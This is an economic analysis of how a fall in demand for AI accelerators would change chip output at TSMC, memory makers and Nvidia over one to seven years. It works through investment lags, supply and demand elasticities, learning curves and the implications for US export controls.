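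Micron's statements from September 2023 support the argument. The company said it had moved some idle machines to newer processes, which need more steps per wafer, so the same machines can process fewer wafers. Micron called the result a "structural reduction" in capacity, expected other memory makers to have done the same, and warned that rebuilding the capacity would take a long time. Intel went further with its older processes. According to Rasgon, it scrapped machines and sold them off for very little, and later ran short of that capacity.

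The evidence has other weaknesses. For its spending comparison, CNAS cites company data for TSMC, SK Hynix and Micron but not Samsung, which was then the largest memory maker and kept its chip investment roughly level in 2023. Total spending also doesn't show what the companies stopped buying. Micron halved its equipment purchases but spent more on construction and raised its planned investment in HBM. SK Hynix spread its cut evenly across infrastructure and equipment, according to The Hans India's *SK hynix reports 60% drop in Q3 profit*. CNAS names clean rooms, the dust-free halls where chips are made, as a main reason supply responds slowly, so SK Hynix's cut probably limited output in 2026 more than Micron's did.

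Based on the DRAM table, production in 2023 would have been about 15% higher if it had followed its long-term trend. If that gap had lasted until 2026, the world would have had roughly 15% more memory without the slump. But SK Hynix's customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply, so a shortage would very probably have occurred anyway. The investment cuts made it worse, but the main cause was demand for AI, which grew faster than the chipmakers had planned for.

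Still, 15% is a large loss. The fall in demand for phones and computers in 2022 seems to have reduced the supply of AI chips four years later. Because these products share factories, a slump in demand for one can reduce production of another.

### What would carry over to a fall in AI demand

Memory makers would probably cut output more slowly in an AI slump than they did in 2022, because their prices could fall further before they lost money. Samsung's average memory price more than tripled in 2026. If it then fell by 55%, as Micron's DRAM price did, it would still be about two thirds higher than in 2025. The companies might still cut production to protect their prices, even though they wouldn't be losing money.

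In 2022, makers of phones, computers and servers all bought less memory at the same time, so nobody was left to buy the surplus. If only AI companies cut back, memory makers could sell some of the memory those companies no longer bought to phone and computer makers. That would support total memory production but not the production of AI chips.

TSMC's own slowdown is the better guide for processor dies. Once AI customers had stopped queuing, TSMC would probably hold its price and leave some production lines idle. Nvidia's purchase commitments would delay this. While they lasted, surplus chips would accumulate at Nvidia, as happened after the cryptocurrency booms. A restriction that affected older chips most would add to the surplus quickly, since fewer buyers want them.

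Customers' own stocks would probably affect orders for AI accelerators too, as they did for other chips in earlier slumps. Because installation takes months, cloud companies hold many chips that are not yet running. A company that became less confident could stop buying for a quarter and still add computing power by installing chips it already had. Orders could then fall much faster than the use of AI, and chipmakers would have trouble telling a short pause from a lasting decline.

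In 2022 Micron cut its investment plans within about four months of the slump's start, before it knew which of the two it was facing. If AI demand falls, chipmakers are therefore likely to cut their investment plans for 2027 and later while their factories are still running at close to full capacity.

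## Investment: how expected demand sets output years later

A factory that TSMC starts to build in 2026 will probably make its first chips in 2028 or 2029. TSMC has to base how much it builds on what it expects customers to want in those years, and today's orders matter only as evidence of that. If a fall in demand looks temporary, TSMC will still build the factory. If it concludes that AI companies will want fewer chips for the rest of the decade, it will build less. Should demand later recover, TSMC will need at least two years to add the missing capacity.

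### From a forecast to a factory

Chip designers such as Nvidia, and the cloud companies that buy from them, tell TSMC how many chips they expect to need over several years. TSMC can't simply add up these forecasts, because each customer plans for its own success. If two designers each expect to win 60% of a market, their forecasts add up to 120% of it. TSMC's C. C. Wei said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that "all the truth together is not a truth", even though he believed what every customer told him.

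TSMC discounts the forecasts, then sets a capital budget for the year, which it can revise. It planned to spend $52–56 billion in 2026 and raised this to $60–64 billion in July. About 70–80% of the money goes to advanced processes for making dies, and 10–20% to packaging, testing and related work.

TSMC then orders machines, often well in advance, while builders put up the factory and its clean rooms. Once the machines are installed, engineers adjust the process until enough of the chips work, and output rises over the following months.

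| Type of expansion | Time until volume production | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new process and the capacity to use it | 5–7 years | A14, the successor to the 2-nanometre process, due in 2028 |
| A new factory for an existing process | 2–4 years | The 3-nanometre factory in Japan, due in 2028 |
| Machines for a finished building | About a year | The second Arizona factory, complete by October 2026 and due to start production in the third quarter of 2027 |
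| Packaging lines | Often under two years | CoWoS capacity, which grew about fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025 |

The packaging figure is inferred from how fast capacity grew. A packaging plant at a new site can take longer. The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* (2026) reports that TSMC aims to have CoWoS in Arizona by 2029, and until then most chips made there must be shipped to Taiwan for packaging.

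Building on a site the company already knows can be quicker. In October 2026, TSMC announced another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, Taiwan, with production due in the first half of 2028, at most 20 months later. It had presumably done some of the preparation before the announcement.

Wei estimates that a new factory takes two to three years. In January, he said the year's spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027, according to *TSMC Risk*, an essay in the technology business newsletter Stratechery. He was aiming at supply for 2028 and 2029. If a restriction took effect at the end of 2026, any resulting change in investment would therefore have little effect on wafer output before 2028, though it could affect packaging sooner.

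### A lasting fall and a cancelled order

Suppose demand for AI chips is 100 this year and TSMC expects it to grow by 30% a year. The table compares three ways demand might turn out lower.

| Demand | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 100 | 130 | 169 | 220 |
| 10% cancelled in year 1 only | 90 | 130 | 169 | 220 |
| 10% lower in every year | 90 | 117 | 152 | 198 |
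| Growth of 20% instead of 30% | 100 | 120 | 144 | 173 |

Factories already under construction will bring capacity to 169 in year 3. Under the original forecast, TSMC needs to add another 51 for year 4. A one-off cancellation doesn't change the amount it needs to add. If demand is 10% lower in every year, TSMC needs to add only 29, which is 43% less. If growth slows to 20%, it needs to add only 4, even if no customer cancels an order.

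The expansion falls by so much because new factories serve only the growth in demand. Economists call this the accelerator effect, a term unrelated to AI accelerators. The loss also recurs each year. With demand permanently 10% lower, output is 22 units below the original path in year 4, 29 in year 5 and 37 in year 6, whereas a one-off cancellation reduces output by at most 10 units.

This example leaves out price cuts and assumes that TSMC builds exactly what it expects to sell and knows which row of the table applies. In practice, a company that loses 10% of its orders has to guess whether they will return. If it thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the loss is permanent, it should lower its forecast for year 4 by about 5 units instead of 22. A law that bars some buyers indefinitely should therefore reduce investment more than a bad quarter at a cloud company, even if both remove the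 same number of orders at first.

### What TSMC expects now

TSMC is planning for demand to keep growing quickly. It spent $41 billion on factories and equipment in 2025, and the midpoint of its spending range for 2026 is about 50% higher. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building and equipping around 20 factories at once, compared with the usual four or five. Cliff Hou, TSMC's deputy co-chief operating officer, said in The Business Times' *TSMC mulls multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips* that the company's planned equipment purchases have roughly doubled over the past year.

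TSMC used to stop adding capacity for a process once it reached the planned level, but it has now decided to build four more factories for its 3-nanometre process, which has been in use for several years.

TSMC has given no figure for spending after 2026, and even the 2027 budget is uncertain. Analysts' average forecast for 2027 is $75 billion, but Goldman Sachs expects $85 billion and UBS $90 billion, according to 张's report of the October call. JPMorgan expects $90 billion in 2027 and $109 billion in 2028, according to 聯合新聞網's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. The bank thinks this spending will add capacity for 117,000 wafers a month in 2027 and 175,000 in 2028, two to three times the usual yearly increase.

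TSMC checks its customers' forecasts against what they are building. Wei said in July that the company was looking at the progress of AI data centres, including their locations and server racks, to make sure its chips would not end up in storage. By October it had sent its own teams to see whether US data centres were under construction and would have power. The findings were good and TSMC still judged that demand exceeded supply, according to 聯合新聞網's *台積前進德州 魏哲家證實已派團隊評估設廠*.

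TSMC can learn from these visits whether customers will be able to install chips over the next year or two, but not whether people will pay for enough AI services in 2029 to keep the new factories full. Much of TSMC's other information comes from cloud companies that want it to build more. Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then.

Memory prices reflect demand more clearly than TSMC's prices do. TSMC avoids sudden increases, and Wei said in July that customers could not survive if it charged four or five times as much, so the shortage mainly lengthens TSMC's queue. Memory prices have more than tripled, so a fall in demand would probably reduce memory makers' profits, and perhaps their planned investment, while TSMC's prices stayed the same. SK Hynix's long-term contracts should soften that effect for a time.

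### The case that TSMC's caution holds AI back

Stratechery argues that TSMC is holding back the whole AI industry. It blames today's chip shortage on TSMC's lower investment in 2023 and 2024, when cloud companies were spending more after the release of ChatGPT. Those companies now lose revenue because they can't get enough chips. The essay adds that even TSMC's large budget for 2026 was growing more slowly than cloud companies' spending.

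In January Wei said he was "very nervous" about whether AI demand was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". A foundry's buildings and machines cost the same whether or not they are in use, and excess capacity can push down its prices for years.

A sensible foundry might build less than its customers would like. Suppose a new factory costs $20 billion, roughly the lowest reported cost per factory for those TSMC may build in Texas. After running costs, it earns $40 billion over its life if demand is strong and $5 billion if it isn't. TSMC therefore gains $20 billion or loses $15 billion, and should build only if the chance of strong demand is above 43% (15/35).

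Suppose cloud companies also gain $30 billion from the extra chips if demand arrives. TSMC and its customers together would then gain $50 billion if it arrives and lose $15 billion if it doesn't, so the factory is worth building for the group if the chance of demand is above 23% (15/65). At a 30% chance, TSMC declines to build a factory that its customers would want. Stratechery describes this as TSMC shifting its risk onto the cloud companies, and argues that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC invest more.

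The timing fits this account, but the case against TSMC is weaker than it looks in hindsight. Some of its 3-nanometre lines were idle in early 2025, so factories started two years earlier would probably have opened when there was already spare capacity. They would have been full by the end of that year but would have added few accelerators, because packaging and HBM were scarcer than wafers. The essay also appeared before TSMC added $8 billion to its 2026 budget.

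The Daily Upside reports that TSMC's total capacity has grown by only a mid-single-digit percentage each year since 2024. This is limited evidence for the argument because total capacity includes older processes, so it can grow slowly even while TSMC converts its most advanced lines and expands packaging several times over.

### Would a modest fall reduce investment?

If TSMC plans to make fewer chips than it expects customers to want, a small fall in demand might only shorten the queue. That depends on why TSMC plans below its own forecast. Suppose customers' forecasts for 2029 total 300, TSMC expects actual demand of 220, and it plans capacity of 180.

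| For 2029 | Before | After a lasting 10% fall |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' forecasts added together | 300 | 270 |
| TSMC's own estimate of demand | 220 | 198 |
| TSMC's plan, if it can't build any faster | 180 | 180 |
| TSMC's plan, if it builds a fixed share of its estimate | 180 | 162 |

If the availability of machines and builders limits TSMC, it would keep its plan at 180, because even the lower estimate is above that. If TSMC is holding back out of caution, it would cut the plan by 10%, even though customers would still be waiting in 2029.

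There is evidence for both. Around 20 simultaneous projects must strain any company's engineers, and TSMC said in October that equipment was in short supply. That month it also raised its forecast for 2026 revenue growth from slightly over 40% to about 44% without changing its capital budget, though it had less than three months left in the year to spend more.

In July TSMC said it saw no bottlenecks to its expansion plans, which suggests that it had sized them according to its own judgement of demand. It raised its budget when customers signalled stronger demand. Wei would not give a firm schedule for an additional $100 billion of investment in Arizona, because the timing would depend on the market and on customers' demand. Focus Taiwan reported that TSMC's finance chief, Wendell Huang, expects spending to keep rising in line with customer demand. TSMC would presumably also scale back its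 plans if it expected demand to fall.

In 2027 and most of 2028, a modest fall in demand would very probably shorten the queue for wafers without reducing output, because the factories are already under construction and TSMC has little to gain by leaving a nearly finished one empty. A lasting fall would probably reduce output somewhat in 2029 and later, because TSMC hasn't yet committed to all the projects for those years.

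TSMC would be more likely to postpone a factory than abandon it. If it delayed by one year a tenth of the capacity JPMorgan expects it to add in 2028, it would make 210,000 fewer wafers. Those wafers could have supplied dies for about 1.3 million Rubin GPUs, at the rate Chiam and colleagues give. Much of the new capacity will serve other products and newer processes, so the actual loss of accelerators would be smaller.

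Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, expects a faster response. If the biggest buyers slowed their spending, chipmakers "would feel it quickly", he says in The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026). That seems right for share prices and investment plans, but less convincing for the output of factories with customers waiting, unless the slowdown is large enough to clear the backlog of orders.

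### Who pays if demand falls

A customer can persuade TSMC to build by taking on some of the risk. If customers guarantee that the $20 billion factory in the example will earn at least $17 billion after running costs, TSMC's possible loss falls from $15 billion to $3 billion, and it should build if the chance of strong demand is above 13% (3/23). A later fall in expected demand is less likely to stop the project. Customers will instead pay for capacity they don't need, or take chips they can't use profitably.

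TSMC doesn't need its customers' cash to build factories. In the quarter to September 2026, it spent NT$443 billion on factories and equipment, about half of the NT$920 billion its operations brought in, and ended the quarter with cash and securities worth about $126 billion. It could keep investing through a short slump if it remained confident about future demand. But it can also refuse projects it thinks are too risky, so customers' guarantees influence it more than their loans would. TSMC said in July that it was not financing its customers, or their customers, to support AI demand.

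Nvidia's $390 billion in commitments to its suppliers protects output for a limited period. Only about $118 billion of that falls due after January 2028, around when factories that began construction in 2026 will start to open. Unless Nvidia signs further contracts, TSMC and the memory makers will bear much of the risk of a fall in demand in 2029.

Some customers may have committed further ahead. Telepolis' *TSMC nadal na prowadzeniu* reports that they have effectively reserved the whole output of TSMC's fourth Arizona factory, which will not begin full production until the end of the decade. The report is second-hand and does not give the terms of the reservations. If customers can cancel without paying, TSMC learns little more from a reservation than from a forecast.

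Customers can also pay for factories themselves. Elon Musk is developing a chip factory project called Terafab with Tesla and SpaceX. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that Musk plans to make a test chip in May or June 2027 and start volume production in the second half of 2028, though he acknowledges that these dates are quite uncertain. TSMC's C.C. Wei is discussing whether TSMC could use some of the capacity, and is open to different forms of ownership as long as TSMC runs the factory. If Musk's companies owned the building and TSMC operated it, Musk's companies would bear more of the loss in a slump. But Musk wants Terafab to run its own factories, and the companies have announced no agreement.

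Governments bear part of the risk through subsidies. According to The Business Times, TSMC's possible campus in Texas depends on Congress extending a 35% tax credit that is due to expire at the end of 2026. For the factory in the example, the credit would be worth up to $7 billion. With the full credit, TSMC would gain $27 billion if demand were strong and lose $8 billion if it were weak, so building would be worthwhile if the chance of strong demand were above 23%, rather than 43%. Whether Congress extends the credit could matter more for some factories than a modest change in chip demand.

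### Learning from production

Lower production can also make later chips more expensive. Engineers find faults and improve their methods as they make more of a product, so the cost per unit tends to fall. The usual formula for this learning curve is:

C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

Here C(n) is the cost of a chip once cumulative output has reached n, and b measures how quickly the company learns. If cost falls by 20% each time cumulative output doubles, b is about 0.32.

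Suppose a new accelerator costs $10,000 to make when cumulative output reaches 1 million. When cumulative output has doubled three times, to 8 million, it costs $5,120. If a restriction reduces cumulative output by 20%, to 6.4 million, it costs about $5,500, which is 7% more.

This can be added to the pass-through formula. In the simple version, a 1% fall in output goes with a price fall of 1/s per cent. If output stays 1% lower for long enough, cumulative output will also be about 1% lower, and the lost learning adds b per cent back to the price. The result is:

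Pass-through = 1 / (1 + d × (1/s − b))

With a supply elasticity of 3 and a demand elasticity of 1, the simple formula gives a pass-through of 75%. Learning at 20% per doubling raises this to 99%. If supply were even more elastic, pass-through would exceed 100%, because the higher cost from lost learning would drive away some of the remaining buyers.

The 20% rate has some support from memory chips. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) found the same average rate across seven generations of DRAM sold between 1974 and 1992. But it also found that experience with one generation did little to lower the cost of the next. If this holds for AI chips, lost Blackwell sales would do little to raise the cost of the accelerators Nvidia sells in 2030.

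Nvidia's high margins weaken the effect further. If Nvidia kept the same dollar margin on each chip, a 7% increase in cost would raise the price by only about 2%. In the formula, learning would then raise pass-through from 75% to about 80%.

Early production is expensive. TSMC expected the rapid start of 2-nanometre production to reduce its gross margin by 3–4 percentage points in the second half of 2026. That reduction includes the cost of new machines that are not yet fully used, so it doesn't measure how much costs fall as TSMC gains experience.

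### Research and new entrants

A fall in revenue might also reduce spending on research, as Nvidia has argued about its lost sales in China. TSMC, at least, could easily afford to maintain its research spending. In the quarter to September 2026, its total operating expenses, including research, were about $3.6 billion, while its operating profit was about $27 billion.

A new process costs about the same to develop whether it later produces 1 million wafers or 900,000, so a smaller expected market reduces the return on research and might lead TSMC to spend less on it. Because a process takes five to seven years to reach volume production, any effect of a cut in research spending in 2027 would appear in the 2030s. The effect should be small for a company as profitable as TSMC and larger for competitors that earn much less.

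Those competitors may matter more than learning or research. Intel, Samsung and Terafab benefit from orders that TSMC can't fill. In the 2029 example, TSMC estimates demand at 220 and plans to supply 180, which leaves 40 for others. A 10% fall reduces demand to 198 and leaves them 18. TSMC's queue gets shorter and its plan doesn't change, but the other foundries lose more than half of their potential market and might cancel factories.

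There are some signs that such a market exists. JPMorgan says some TSMC customers have started to assess Intel and Samsung, although it expects TSMC to stay about one process generation ahead. Wei says new competitors have no shortcut, since choosing a process, designing for it and preparing capacity takes about five years. He has an interest in saying so, but Terafab's much shorter schedule does look optimistic. If the entrants would have failed anyway, a fall in demand that discourages them reduces the world's chip supply only a little.

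The evidence that these slower effects push long-run pass-through above the simple formula is therefore weak. Learning alone could push it higher only if the learning carried over between generations and was fully reflected in prices. Losing a successful entrant could have a larger effect, especially if competition would have made TSMC build more, but nobody knows whether any current candidate will succeed.

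### Replacing lost customers

Chip designers may respond to a loss of sales by creating new demand, which would make long-run pass-through lower than the formula suggests. During a shortage, a designer has little reason to help new buyers because it can already sell everything it makes. If a large customer leaves and the shortage ends, the designer might offer loans, adapt its chips for other uses or help smaller companies build data centres.

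Suppose Nvidia loses 100,000 purchases a year and its efforts bring in 40,000 purchases from buyers who would not otherwise have bought accelerators, even at a lower price. The lasting loss of demand is then 60,000. If the formula gives a pass-through of 75%, output falls by 45,000, or 45% of the original loss.

Nvidia's guarantees for its customers suggest it is willing to spend heavily to replace lost buyers. Wei said in July that many new companies were entering AI, so TSMC was not worried about depending on a few large buyers. But buyers who would have come anyway don't count as replacements, because their orders were already part of expected demand. Replacement also seems easier after one country or company stops buying than after a general loss of confidence, when most potential customers want fewer chips and lenders are wary.

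Nvidia would have to find new customers, or convince TSMC that it could, before TSMC reduced its budgets. If TSMC decided not to start a factory in 2027 and Nvidia found new customers in 2029, those customers would have to wait for TSMC to build one.

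## A worked estimate over one, three and seven years

Queues, purchase commitments, shared factories and investment affect output on different timescales. One way to combine these effects is to apply the pass-through formula at one, three and seven years, with a higher supply elasticity each time. There seems to be no published supply elasticity for AI accelerators, so the elasticities in this table are assumptions and the results are only illustrative.

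| Time since demand fell | Supply elasticity | Demand elasticity | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year | 0–0.1 | 0.5–2 | 0–17% |
| Three years | 0.5–1 | 0.5–2 | 20–67% |
| Seven years | 2–5 | 0.5–2 | 50–91% |

The low end of each result combines the least responsive supply with the most responsive buyers, and the high end does the reverse. At seven years, the low end is 2/(2 + 2) = 50% and the high end is 5/(5 + 0.5) = 91%.

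### Where the ranges come from

The one-year range starts from the formula for shared inputs, which gave AI buyers a supply elasticity of 0.17 for packaging, 0.17 for HBM and 0.5 for 3-nanometre wafers. These combine to about 0.2 if the three inputs cost the same. But the supply of chips already in production hardly responds to price. If supply doesn't respond for six months and then has an elasticity of 0.2 for the next six, the average for the year is 0.1, the top of the range. At the bottom of the range, Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers keep every line running all year.

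After three years, TSMC has had time to move machines between processes, and memory makers have had time to switch wafers from HBM to ordinary DRAM. If AI chips take 40% of 3- to 5-nanometre wafers and 25% of DRAM wafers, the elasticities for those two inputs are about 1 and 1.9. Packaging has few other customers, but TSMC can cancel expansions it hasn't started, so its elasticity might rise to 0.4, though that figure is a guess. The combined elasticity for all three inputs is then about 0.75, the middle of the range. Many of the factories due to open by then are already under construction, which keeps it from being higher.

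By the seventh year, much of the output will come from factories that nobody has started to build. If each new factory costs about the same as the last, supply is elastic, because a small but lasting change in price can have a large effect on how many factories chipmakers build. This elasticity is limited because few companies can build such factories, ASML can deliver only a limited number of machines, and TSMC expands cautiously. The range of 2–5 is a judgement about how much those limits matter, and it is the least certain of the three.

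The range for demand elasticity is wide because the available prices aren't enough to estimate how accelerator buyers respond to price changes. *Economic Consequences of Section 232 Tariffs on Semiconductor Imports* (2026), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, cites an elasticity of 1.3 for information and communications technology goods. That falls inside the range, but most of those goods are very different from AI accelerators.

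### Published estimates for memory and metals

The closest published figures for chips come from *Dynamic Random Access Memory*, a 1999 report by the U.S. International Trade Commission. The report followed Micron's 1998 complaint that Taiwanese companies were selling DRAM in the United States below fair value. Commission staff estimated a supply elasticity of 0.3–0.5 for US producers and a demand elasticity of 0.3–0.7. Those figures imply a pass-through of 30–63%, well above the one-year range for AI chips.

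The staff reached these numbers by judgement, not statistical estimation. They first suggested a supply elasticity of 0.5–1.0, then accepted Micron's argument that it was lower because US factories were about 94% full. The figure also describes shipments to American customers, which producers could raise by exporting less, so it may overstate how much production would change. Still, it is close to the 0.2–0.5 suggested by the memory slump of 2022–23.

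The staff thought demand for DRAM was inelastic partly because DRAM made up only 5–10% of the cost of a personal computer, so even a large change in its price barely affected the computer's price. Accelerators make up far more of the cost of an AI server, so their buyers should respond more strongly to price than computer makers did. This is a reason to use a higher range for the elasticity of demand for AI chips.

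Mining offers a comparison over longer periods because, like chipmaking, it needs expensive sites that take years to open. In *Energy Transition Metals*, Boer, Pescatori and Stuermer (2022) used price and production records that go back to 1879 for copper. They separated changes in demand for one metal from changes in the world economy and disruptions to supply, then measured how output followed the price. The pass-through figures in the table assume a demand elasticity of 1.

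| Product | Supply elasticity in the same year | Pass-through | Supply elasticity after 20 years | Pass-through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 0.40 | 29% | 0.86 | 46% |
| Cobalt | 0.33 | 25% | 0.86 | 46% |
| Nickel | 0.70 | 41% | 1.44 | 59% |
| Lithium | 1.25 | 56% | 2.01 | 67% |

Supply becomes more elastic with time for all four metals, as the estimate for chips assumes. But even after 20 years, only lithium reaches the bottom of the 2–5 range estimated for chips after seven. One reason to expect chip supply to be more elastic is that miners tend to use the best deposits first, so the next mine may cost more than the last, while TSMC can build a second factory much like the first. That probably doesn't justify an elasticity several times as high, so the lower half of the seven-year range looks more credible than the upper half.

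Vertier, Jacolin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Minerals*, followed 318 mines in 43 countries from 2000 to 2019. Across eight minerals, they found a supply elasticity of about 0.5 one year after a change in demand, and it stayed near that for five years. Because they tracked individual mines, the result probably leaves out most of the output from mines that opened in response to a higher price, so it is a better guide to how much existing chip factories produce than to how many new ones companies build. Supply was less elastic at first for minerals whose production was concentrated in fewer mines, though the difference faded after three to five years. Few industries are as concentrated as advanced chipmaking, so this supports a low elasticity for the first year.

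None of these markets had a queue of customers and a dominant buyer that had promised to take several years of output. The sensitivity test below includes the published figures because they are better evidence than the assumed ones for a market without those features.

### A lasting cut and a one-year cut

Suppose buyers purchase 100,000 fewer accelerators a year for seven years than they otherwise would. Assume the pass-through is 5% in the first two years, 40% in the next two, and 75% in the last three. With a demand elasticity of 1, these rates correspond to supply elasticities of about 0.05, 0.67 and 3.

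| Years | Lost purchases | Pass-through | Chips never made | Chips that other buyers take |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 200,000 | 5% | 10,000 | 190,000 |
| 3–4 | 200,000 | 40% | 80,000 | 120,000 |
| 5–7 | 300,000 | 75% | 225,000 | 75,000 |
| Total | 700,000 | 45% | 315,000 | 385,000 |

The low ends of the three ranges would give a total of 190,000, or 27%, and the high ends about 439,000, or 63%.

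Most of the lost production comes in the last three years, so the total depends on how many years are counted. If the cut continued for ten years, with pass-through still at 75%, the share of lost purchases that become lost production would rise to 54%. This share also rises if the restriction removes a constant percentage of a growing market, because more of the lost purchases then fall in the years when supply responds most. If lost purchases start at 100,000 and grow by 30% a year, the share is 58%.

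Now suppose the same cut lasts only one year and chipmakers don't change their investment plans. At a pass-through of 5%, they make 5,000 fewer chips and other buyers take the remaining 95,000. After that year, demand and capacity are both back on their original paths.

If chipmakers instead allow for a one-in-four chance that the buyers have left permanently, they might make 10,000 fewer chips in each of years 3 and 4, a quarter of the reduction on the first path. The one-year cut would then reduce the world's supply by 25,000 chips instead of 5,000, and four fifths of that loss would come after demand had recovered.

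### What changes the result most

The next table varies the seven-year path. Where it changes the demand elasticity, the supply elasticities stay the same.

| Change | Pass-through over the seven years | Chips never made | Share of lost purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5%, then 40%, then 75% | 315,000 | 45% |
| Demand elasticity of 0.5 | 9%, then 57%, then 86% | 390,000 | 56% |
| Demand elasticity of 2 | 2%, then 25%, then 60% | 235,000 | 34% |
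| Published elasticities | 29%, then 33%, then 46% | 263,000 | 38% |
| Suppliers take two extra years to accept that the fall will last | 5% for four years, 40% for two, 75% for one | 175,000 | 25% |
| Unmet demand lasts four years, and suppliers foresee its end | 0% for four years, then 75% | 225,000 | 32% |
| Unmet demand lasts four years, and suppliers do not foresee its end | 0% for four years, 5% for two, 40% for one | 50,000 | 7% |
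| No unmet demand, and idle factories from the start | 75% throughout | 525,000 | 75% |

The row for published elasticities uses 0.4 for the first two years (copper's figure, and the middle of the range for DRAM), 0.5 for the next two, and 0.86 for the last three. These values shift some of the loss from later years to earlier ones, so the total changes less than the yearly figures do.

Unmet demand makes the largest difference. If the queue of other buyers lasts four years, they take all 400,000 of the chips that would otherwise be lost in that time, and later output depends on how much suppliers invested while the queue lasted. If TSMC expects the queue to disappear in year 5, it can start fewer factories in years 2 and 3, and output drops as soon as the queue is gone. Otherwise the adjustment starts four years late. The evidence on how TSMC plans its investment is mixed, so an estimate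 between 7% and 32% seems reasonable if the queue lasts four years. However, four years from now is at the far end of the period for which C. C. Wei expects strong demand.

The last row shows the opposite case. The low one-year elasticity applies only while customers are waiting or have committed to buy. Without such customers, pass-through might be roughly 75% from the start, as in the typical industry that Boehm and Pandalai-Nayar studied. The one-year cut would then be 75,000 chips instead of 5,000. The same restriction could therefore reduce first-year production fifteen times as much in a slump as in a shortage.

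What suppliers believe matters nearly as much. A delay of two years lowers the total from 315,000 to 175,000, and if they never reacted, pass-through would stay at 5% and the total would be 35,000. (Seven years is a long time to go on expecting customers who don't come back, so that case is only a lower limit.)

The response of other buyers matters less than either of these. Quadrupling the demand elasticity from 0.5 to 2 lowers the total from 56% to 34%.

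### Counting chips, computing power or dollars

All of these totals count chips, and they can mislead when the freed inputs go into a different product. Suppose customers cancel 100,000 accelerators that cost $35,000 each and have 2.5 times the computing power of an H100. TSMC and the memory makers use the freed capacity for 110,000 chips that a cloud company designs for itself. Each has 2.3 times the power of an H100, like Google's TPUv7, and costs the cloud company $10,000. (The other numbers are invented.)

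| Measure | Cancelled chips | Chips made instead | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 100,000 | 110,000 | +10% |
| Computing power, in H100s | 250,000 | 253,000 | +1% |
| Sales | $3.5 billion | $1.1 billion | −69% |

The world would have slightly more computing power than before, even though most of the sales revenue would have disappeared. Revenue falls because the cloud company doesn't pay a designer's large margin on chips it designs itself. A fall in Nvidia's revenue is therefore poor evidence of a fall in world supply.

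Measuring supply in computing power rather than number of chips also gives more weight to the later years of the seven-year path, because a chip sold in year 7 will be much more powerful than one sold in year 1. If computing power per chip grows by 40% a year, the chips that are never made would account for 45% of the lost purchases but 61% of their computing power, since most of them are late chips. The 61% figure is more useful for estimating how much AI the world can train, and the 45% figure for estimating demand for packaging or factory space.

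### Data that would narrow the ranges

Private companies hold nearly all of the missing information.

| Data | What it would help to establish | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation terms, minimum purchases and prepayments | How long production continues after demand falls | Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, TSMC and the memory makers |
| Cancelled, postponed and duplicate orders | How much of the queue is real | Chip designers and TSMC |
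| Utilisation of each process and packaging line | Whether a lost order leaves machines idle | TSMC, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
| Prices paid after discounts, and the quantities customers asked for | Demand elasticity | Chip designers and cloud companies |
| Chips delivered but not yet running | How far orders could fall before the use of AI does | Cloud companies |
| Demand forecasts behind each year's capital budget | Whether suppliers think a fall will last | TSMC and the memory makers |

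TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, so Epoch AI takes analysts' year-end figures and assumes steady growth between them. It estimates the number of 3-nanometre wafers from TSMC's revenue by assuming a price of about $20,000 each, although customers pay different prices. Epoch AI's quarterly counts for 2025 are 4–13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

Nvidia's accounts have a similar gap, because they divide the $21.4 billion of inventory it held in January 2026 into raw materials, unfinished goods and finished goods, but not by product. Epoch AI therefore has to assume that 70–80% of it relates to data centre GPUs. A breakdown by model would show whether inventory was growing because sales were about to grow or because buyers had lost interest in an older chip.

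Of these data, contract terms would be the easiest for a government to demand, but they mainly affect the first two years, when going from one end of the assumed range to the other changes the total by only about 33,000 chips. For the last three years, the difference is about 123,000 chips. Data on suppliers' forecasts and on how buyers respond to price would therefore narrow the estimate more.

Nvidia may soon have unusually good evidence on how buyers respond to higher prices, because rising component costs are driving the price increase due in its next financial year. It could compare each customer's requests, as well as deliveries, before and after the increase, because the queue limits what it can ship. Demand is growing fast enough to hide much of the effect, so the comparison would work best between customers whose prices changed at different times.

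## What pass-through implies for export controls

An export ban removes buyers from the market by law. Suppose a government bars sales to a country that would otherwise buy 100,000 accelerators a year. If the ban holds, that country loses 100,000 chips a year regardless of pass-through. Pass-through determines how many of those chips go to other buyers.

| When the ban applies | Pass-through | Chips for other buyers | World output |
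|---|---|---|---|
| In a shortage, with a queue longer than 100,000 | 0% | +100,000 | No change |
| With idle factories | 75% | +25,000 | −75,000 |
| Years 3–4 of a lasting ban | 40% | +60,000 | −40,000 |
| Years 5–7 of a lasting ban | 75% | +25,000 | −75,000 |

The last two rows use the rates from the seven-year estimate and assume that chipmakers had planned to serve the barred country. If they had not planned on those sales, they would not cancel any factories because of the ban. Nvidia already excludes data centre computing in China from its forecasts, so a new ban on that market would probably have little effect on what TSMC builds.

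Permitting exports adds demand, so the same calculation applies in reverse. At the elasticities used earlier, a new customer for 100,000 chips takes about 91,000 from other buyers when factories are full, but only 25,000 when factories are idle. Over several years, a dependable new market also gives TSMC a reason to build more capacity, though that reason is much weaker if Washington can withdraw the export licence at any time.

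### The US rule of January 2026

The United States began permitting such exports with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. Under the rule, the bureau reviews applications to sell Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips to China case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them.

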